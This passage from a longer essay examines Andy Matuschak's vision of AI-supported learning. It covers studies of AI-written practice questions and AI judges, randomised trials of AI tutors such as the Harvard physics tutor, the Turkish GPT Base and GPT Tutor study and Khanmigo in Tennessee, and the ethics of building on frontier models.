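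Models usually found the right topic but wrote questions with faults of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the strongest model they tested, produced unusable questions roughly a third of the time. Off-topic questions do little harm because people reject them at a glance. Faulty ones do more harm, since the learner reads them carefully, tries to answer and may discover only after several reviews that they don't work. If the AI wrote a new question for every review, Sam also couldn't check them in advance.

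The study also tested whether an AI judge could do the filtering that Matuschak hoped for in 2024. Models reliably rejected questions on the wrong topic, but none was right more than 70% of the time when separating faulty questions from usable ones. Given a written list of faults, they were good at detecting missing context, with an F1 of 0.87, but poor at detecting questions with several valid answers, with scores between 0.32 and 0.50. Even when a model was shown the best question beside three weaker ones, it chose a broken one about a third of the time.

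Such a judge would help little, by a rough calculation. If 33 of 100 questions are unusable and the judge correctly classifies about 70% of both the good and the bad questions, it would discard about 23 bad ones and 20 good ones. About 57 would remain, 10 of them bad. Roughly one in six of Sam's questions would still be bad, and Sam would have lost almost a third of the good ones.

Newer models were not clearly better. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did worse than its much older Sonnet 3.7, and the trend over time was, if anything, slightly downward. This is surprising because models have improved so much at tasks with answers a program can check. Kirkby and Matuschak's explanation is that good judgement about questions comes from reviewing thousands of them and noticing which ones fail. AI companies have released stronger models since these tests, and the results may not hold for them.

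### Whose taste, and is automation worth wanting?

Another explanation is that the models' questions didn't suit the preferences of two people. Kirkby and Matuschak rated most of the questions themselves, with some help from other experienced users of memory systems, and they acknowledge that the ratings may reflect personal preferences. The study has no independent human baseline. If skilled question writers who had never met the pair also produced unusable questions a third of the time, we could conclude little about AI from the result. People do find the task difficult. Matuschak reports in *It's particularly difficult to write consistently-remembered prompts for non-technical mnemonic texts* that readers forgot the worst questions in several non-technical essays at least 70% of the time, compared with about half the time for Quantum Country's worst.

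Critics also questioned the models' instructions, which in one published version contained no examples of good questions. Most of the instructions also had versions with examples, but refining them further might still help. The models were also given a description of what each reader found interesting, written by another model that may have misread the highlight. The sources were mainly technical explainers, blog posts and opinion pieces, with no textbooks, so the results may not apply to Sam's reading on filters.

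The objection that the ratings reflect personal preference doesn't refute the finding, though. Models did badly at detecting when a question had several valid answers, a fault other people can check for. Whether the ratings are personal also matters less if the aim is a system that suits one user. The AI would then have to learn that user's taste, and these models failed to learn a fairly consistent one from descriptions and examples.

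More importantly, nobody has checked the ratings against what learners remember. Kirkby and Matuschak rated each question from their experience of what lasts, and didn't follow it through months of reviews. They didn't measure how much learners retained with AI-written questions, or compare that with questions the learners or an expert had written. They also didn't test whether practice that varies and deepens improves transfer, which is Matuschak's main reason for wanting it. Quantum Country can't supply this evidence, because two people put great care into its questions and every reader got the same ones.

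Nate Meyvis, who works on the flashcard program Zippyflash, admired the study but doubts that full automation is worth pursuing. He sees reading, highlighting, thinking, writing cards and reviewing them as parts of one process, so he doesn't mind that models can't write the cards alone. His view fits the case for retrieval practice, since someone who writes a question has to decide what the idea is and recall it. But Matuschak says that writing good questions takes a lot of time and effort, and people who find it too laborious get no practice.

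A person and an AI can share the work. In *Spaced repetition, APIs, and generative AI*, Meyvis describes asking a fast model for cards that meet his specifications and reviewing them before adding them to his collection. Matuschak finds it unpleasant to judge questions while reading and would rather correct them during practice, when their faults are easier to see. His early experiments also suggested that models can fairly reliably reword a question that is already good. Sam could therefore write or approve one good question and let the AI vary its wording. This would address the first of Matuschak's complaints but not the other three.

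## Chatbot tutors or help with one's own aims?

Sam talks to the AI in ordinary language, as a learner would with a chatbot tutor, which is a simpler product. A chatbot tutor teaches through conversation in its own window, usually towards set learning goals. When Matuschak gave his talk, most discussion of AI and education was about such tutors, and he praises them with reservations. Language models are very good at answering unusual questions if the learner can state them clearly, and they can often work out why someone is stuck on a routine task. But he thinks most people who imagine chatbot tutors underestimate what a real tutor does.

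### What a hired tutor does

For comparison, Matuschak imagines hiring a postdoc or graduate student to teach him signal processing. He finds such tutors surprisingly affordable because universities pay them so little, though many families would still find them too expensive.

Matuschak would tell a human tutor about his interest in brain-computer interfaces and expect every conversation to serve it, because he wants to help create them and is learning signal processing only for that purpose. A chatbot tutor instead starts from a list of things he ought to know. The human tutor could also sit beside him while he worked, see what he was pointing at and briefly take over the keyboard. He compares the usual chatbot to someone in a windowless box who sees only the scraps of paper the learner passes under the door.

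Over many sessions the tutor would get to know his strengths and confusions. The relationship would also be his first connection to the field he hopes to join, so the lessons would feel like part of the work. The tutor would show him how practitioners think and what they value. Matuschak doubts that "diagnosing misconceptions" was the most valuable part of Aristotle's tutoring of Alexander the Great.

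Some of these complaints are now out of date. Assistants can now see the screen, act in other programs and consult a record of earlier activity. A general assistant will work towards whatever aim the user gives it, so the complaint about purpose now applies mainly to tutors that companies sell to schools. The other two are harder to fix with new features. An AI can describe how a neuroscientist picks a problem, but it isn't a colleague whom Sam might come to resemble. Matuschak doesn't ask it to be one, and says that ideally he would have no tutor and would learn as much as possible from practitioners. This is why the AI sends Sam to a meetup.

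### The case for a tutor for everyone

Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, has made the best-known case for AI tutors. In a 2023 TED Talk, he predicted that AI would transform education by giving every student "an artificially intelligent but amazing personal tutor", as the Miami Herald recalls in *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that randomised evaluations of human tutoring found an average benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations, which would lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. The argument for AI tutors rests on cost, because intensive human tutoring programmes often cost several thousand dollars per student each year, while one more exchange with a language model costs almost nothing.

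Khan also makes a fairness argument in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*. Families with money will always find good tutors, he writes, so schools that ban AI withhold help from the students who have no alternative. Matuschak's talk doesn't address this, and Sam has plenty of alternatives.

The most impressive result for an AI tutor comes from a Harvard physics course. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared the tutor with a demanding alternative, a class in which students work on problems together before the lecturer explains. The trial had 194 students, according to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). Each student had one lesson in class and another with the tutor, in random order. KQED, a public broadcaster, reports that the class and tutor versions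 used the same activities. Kestin gave the AI the feedback notes he had prepared for the class and instructed it to make students try a problem before it gave the answer. On a test straight after the lesson, students had gained roughly twice as much with the tutor as in class.

This is good evidence that a well-prepared chatbot can introduce difficult ideas. It is most relevant when Sam needs to understand filters, and much less relevant to the rest of Sam's project. The tutor relied on material that experienced physics teachers had refined over many years, and no such material will exist for a pipeline Sam has only just chosen. Students with the tutor may also have benefited from working at their own pace, which good printed exercises would allow too. And the study covered only two lessons and tested students immediately, so it can't show what they remembered a month later.

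Kestin's team suggest using AI to introduce students to new material, which would free class time for projects and group work. Matuschak would presumably welcome the projects, but students would still study first and do real work afterwards, an order he objects to.

### What pupils did with the tutors

A trial in a Turkish high school had a worse outcome. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, a paper that appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025, worked with nearly a thousand mathematics pupils. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar ones. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their textbook and notes. Others had GPT Base,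 a chat window much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints and withheld answers. The preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the average scores of the first group and the estimated effect of each AI, which together give these figures:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
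| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Pupils with GPT Base did much better in practice and then about 17% worse in the exam than pupils who had never had AI. The message they sent most often was "What is the answer?" GPT Base, which ran on GPT-4, gave the correct answer only about half the time, but the researchers attribute the lower exam scores mainly to copying rather than to these errors. Pupils with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as the others, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

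Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so pupils who copy from them would get more problems right than in 2023. Sam's AI is closer to GPT Base than to GPT Tutor in that it offers a finished implementation at a click. The pupils had more reason to copy than Sam, since they hadn't chosen the problems and their practice scores counted towards their grades. Still, the adult programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial also learned less with AI. Sam's AI couldn't simply adopt GPT Tutor's design, because teachers had supplied GPT Tutor with a correct solution and a list of common mistakes for every problem, as well as the instruction to withhold answers. The GPT Tutor trial can't separate the effect of the teachers' solutions and lists from that of the instruction, and only the instruction would be available for a project that nobody had prepared.

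Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, also withholds answers, and most students ignored it. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that around 15% of students with access engage with it. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," Khan said in the interview that the Miami Herald reprinted in May 2026. He compared it to sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for students to ask for help, which some will do and most won't. Kristen DiCerbo, the organisation's chief learning officer, added that students "aren't great at asking questions well", and Matuschak's praise for chatbots had depended on that skill.

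Oreopoulos and Low followed pupils for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two year groups to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other year groups carried on as usual, with teachers and other software. The Khan Academy pupils gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more over a school year. The estimate for a full year of active participation is 0.14, and Khan concentrates on this figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. However, the trial tested Khan Academy and Khanmigo together, and Oreopoulos and Low point out that Khan Academy practice without AI produces similar gains.

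The AI may have added so little because pupils seldom used it to work through the maths. Their message records show that 96% tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Just 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial therefore can't show how much the tutor would help someone who wanted to talk to it.

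Encouragement from other people hasn't solved the problem. In the reading trial described in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), students were supposed to do two 30-minute sessions a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. Some students had a person on hand to motivate them, which raised use but not achievement.

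Khan rejects the conclusion that AI tutoring has failed, and says his remarks concerned the first version. Khanmigo can now access the problem on a pupil's screen, and it asks the pupil to explain an answer instead of waiting for a question. In a small experiment in the same Tennessee district, Oreopoulos and colleagues tried a chatbot that appeared unprompted. Pupils worked more slowly but more accurately, and a week later they did slightly better without AI, although the estimate is imprecise. Khan Academy has moved towards the first of Matuschak's principles, guidance inside the work, but the work still comes from the curriculum.

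Research on other tools is similarly mixed. Stanford's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026) identified 52 papers with strong causal evidence in a collection of 1,686. AI seemed more likely to help when students used it to understand new material than when it produced their work, but neither use helped consistently. Schwartz (2026) covered the review for Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, with a warning below the headline that almost all the uses came with caveats.

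In the two reviewed studies closer to Sam's situation, American college students who used general-purpose chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on later tests taken without AI. In one of these studies, students who were better at writing instructions for the AI and checking its answers gained the most. This supports Matuschak's first cheer in the case of capable adults. Some gains in the wider set of studies lasted from three days to a week, but Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet about longer periods, and Sam's project would take months.

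### Who chooses what to learn?

Matuschak's proposal starts from a learner who already has an aim, whereas in the Harvard, Turkish and Tennessee trials someone else had chosen the material. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is "ready to go" for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way. Khan said the results had shown how much motivation matters. Both remarks fit Matuschak's emphasis on motivation, but they also show how much of it his story assumes, since Sam is already highly motivated before the AI does anything.

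A school can't count on that, because few eleven-year-olds in a remedial class have a project that requires fractions. A child who never learns fractions will also have fewer projects to choose from later, so somebody has to decide for the child what to learn, at least for a while.

In his July 2024 essay on the Primer, the interactive book that raises a poor girl called Nell in *The Diamond Age*, Matuschak says he is thinking about what he wants "as a capable, curious adult", not about helping children through a curriculum. He admires the Primer's hands-on lessons and attention to emotion, but he no longer wants to build it, partly because its agenda is hidden from Nell. It responds to her curiosity only on side quests, while its central story teaches what its makers decided she should know. Matuschak calls this immoral and also self-defeating, because the man who commissioned the Primer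 wanted independent thinkers, yet Nell never starts a substantial project on her own initiative.

Matuschak also objects in the essay that Nell learns in isolation, with no purpose outside the lesson, in a fantasy whose characters exist only to influence her. He rejects the hope of disguising all learning as games, too. Good game designers first find something fun to play, then work out what players need to learn, so there is no reason to expect that a good game can be made about any given topic. If children were free to refuse an educational game, it would also have to compete with *Fortnite*.

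The objection to a hidden agenda is persuasive, but it doesn't settle what schools should do, because a teacher can choose what pupils learn and still tell them openly what it is and why. Matuschak accepts a good deal of structure when it serves people's own goals. His example is Y Combinator, a programme for start-up founders that imposes talks, deadlines and regular feedback on people who badly want their companies to succeed. He calls his alternative to the Primer an enabling environment: surroundings, including software, that help people do and learn what matters to them.

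This is a concern with Sam's AI too, because its suggestions strongly influence an agenda that is supposed to be Sam's. Unlike Nell, Sam can refuse any suggestion and see most of the reasons behind it. But a beginner would struggle to notice a better project that the AI never mentioned.

The software developer Simon Willison recommended the Primer essay on his weblog, describing it as drawing on fifteen years of experience to critique the vision (Willison, 2024). A web search found no named responses to the talk itself. Academic papers may cite the talk, and designers may have borrowed from it without writing about it, so the lack of published comment is weak evidence of how influential it has been.

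### The ethics of building on frontier models

Matuschak ends the talk with a note on ethics. He is "tremendously worried" about the social effects of AI in general, including despots locking in their power, easier access to bioweapons, and economic chaos. He says he wouldn't feel ethically comfortable researching more powerful frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time.

Matuschak's main moral concern about learning is that a "condescending, authoritarian frame" will dominate, in which AI finds out where "defective kids" are wrong or ignorant and fills their heads with what is good for them. He admits this is a caricature. He prefers the old description of the computer as a bicycle for the mind, because a bicycle takes its riders wherever they want to go. But he finds even that description inadequate, because people doing creative work are often heading somewhere that isn't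 on any map.

Matuschak's use of frontier models may be inconsistent with his decision not to help advance them. Customers' fees help pay for the next model, and an appealing use of AI adds to the demand for it. Sam's assistant also needed abilities that the models of 2024 lacked, so the vision depended on other people doing research that Matuschak wouldn't do himself. His later work with Ozzie Kirkby comes closer to advancing the models, because the two published where models fail at writing practice questions, which gave AI companies a description of something to improve.

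Matuschak doesn't address the question in the talk. The best reply on his behalf is that the dangers he lists come from powerful general abilities and the people who control them, and better practice questions barely add to either. One small project's fees won't noticeably change how fast the companies move, whereas a researcher who makes frontier models more powerful contributes directly to those dangers. If companies are going to build these models anyway, it is also worth having people show how to use them without condescending to learners.

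That seems a sufficient defence of a small research project. The defence would be weaker if the idea succeeded, because millions of people relying on an assistant like Sam's would bring in a lot of money and create demand for stronger models. Running the AI on Sam's own computer, as Matuschak proposes for privacy, might reduce the payments. But a very capable model that anyone can run at home is harder to keep from someone who wants help with a bioweapon.
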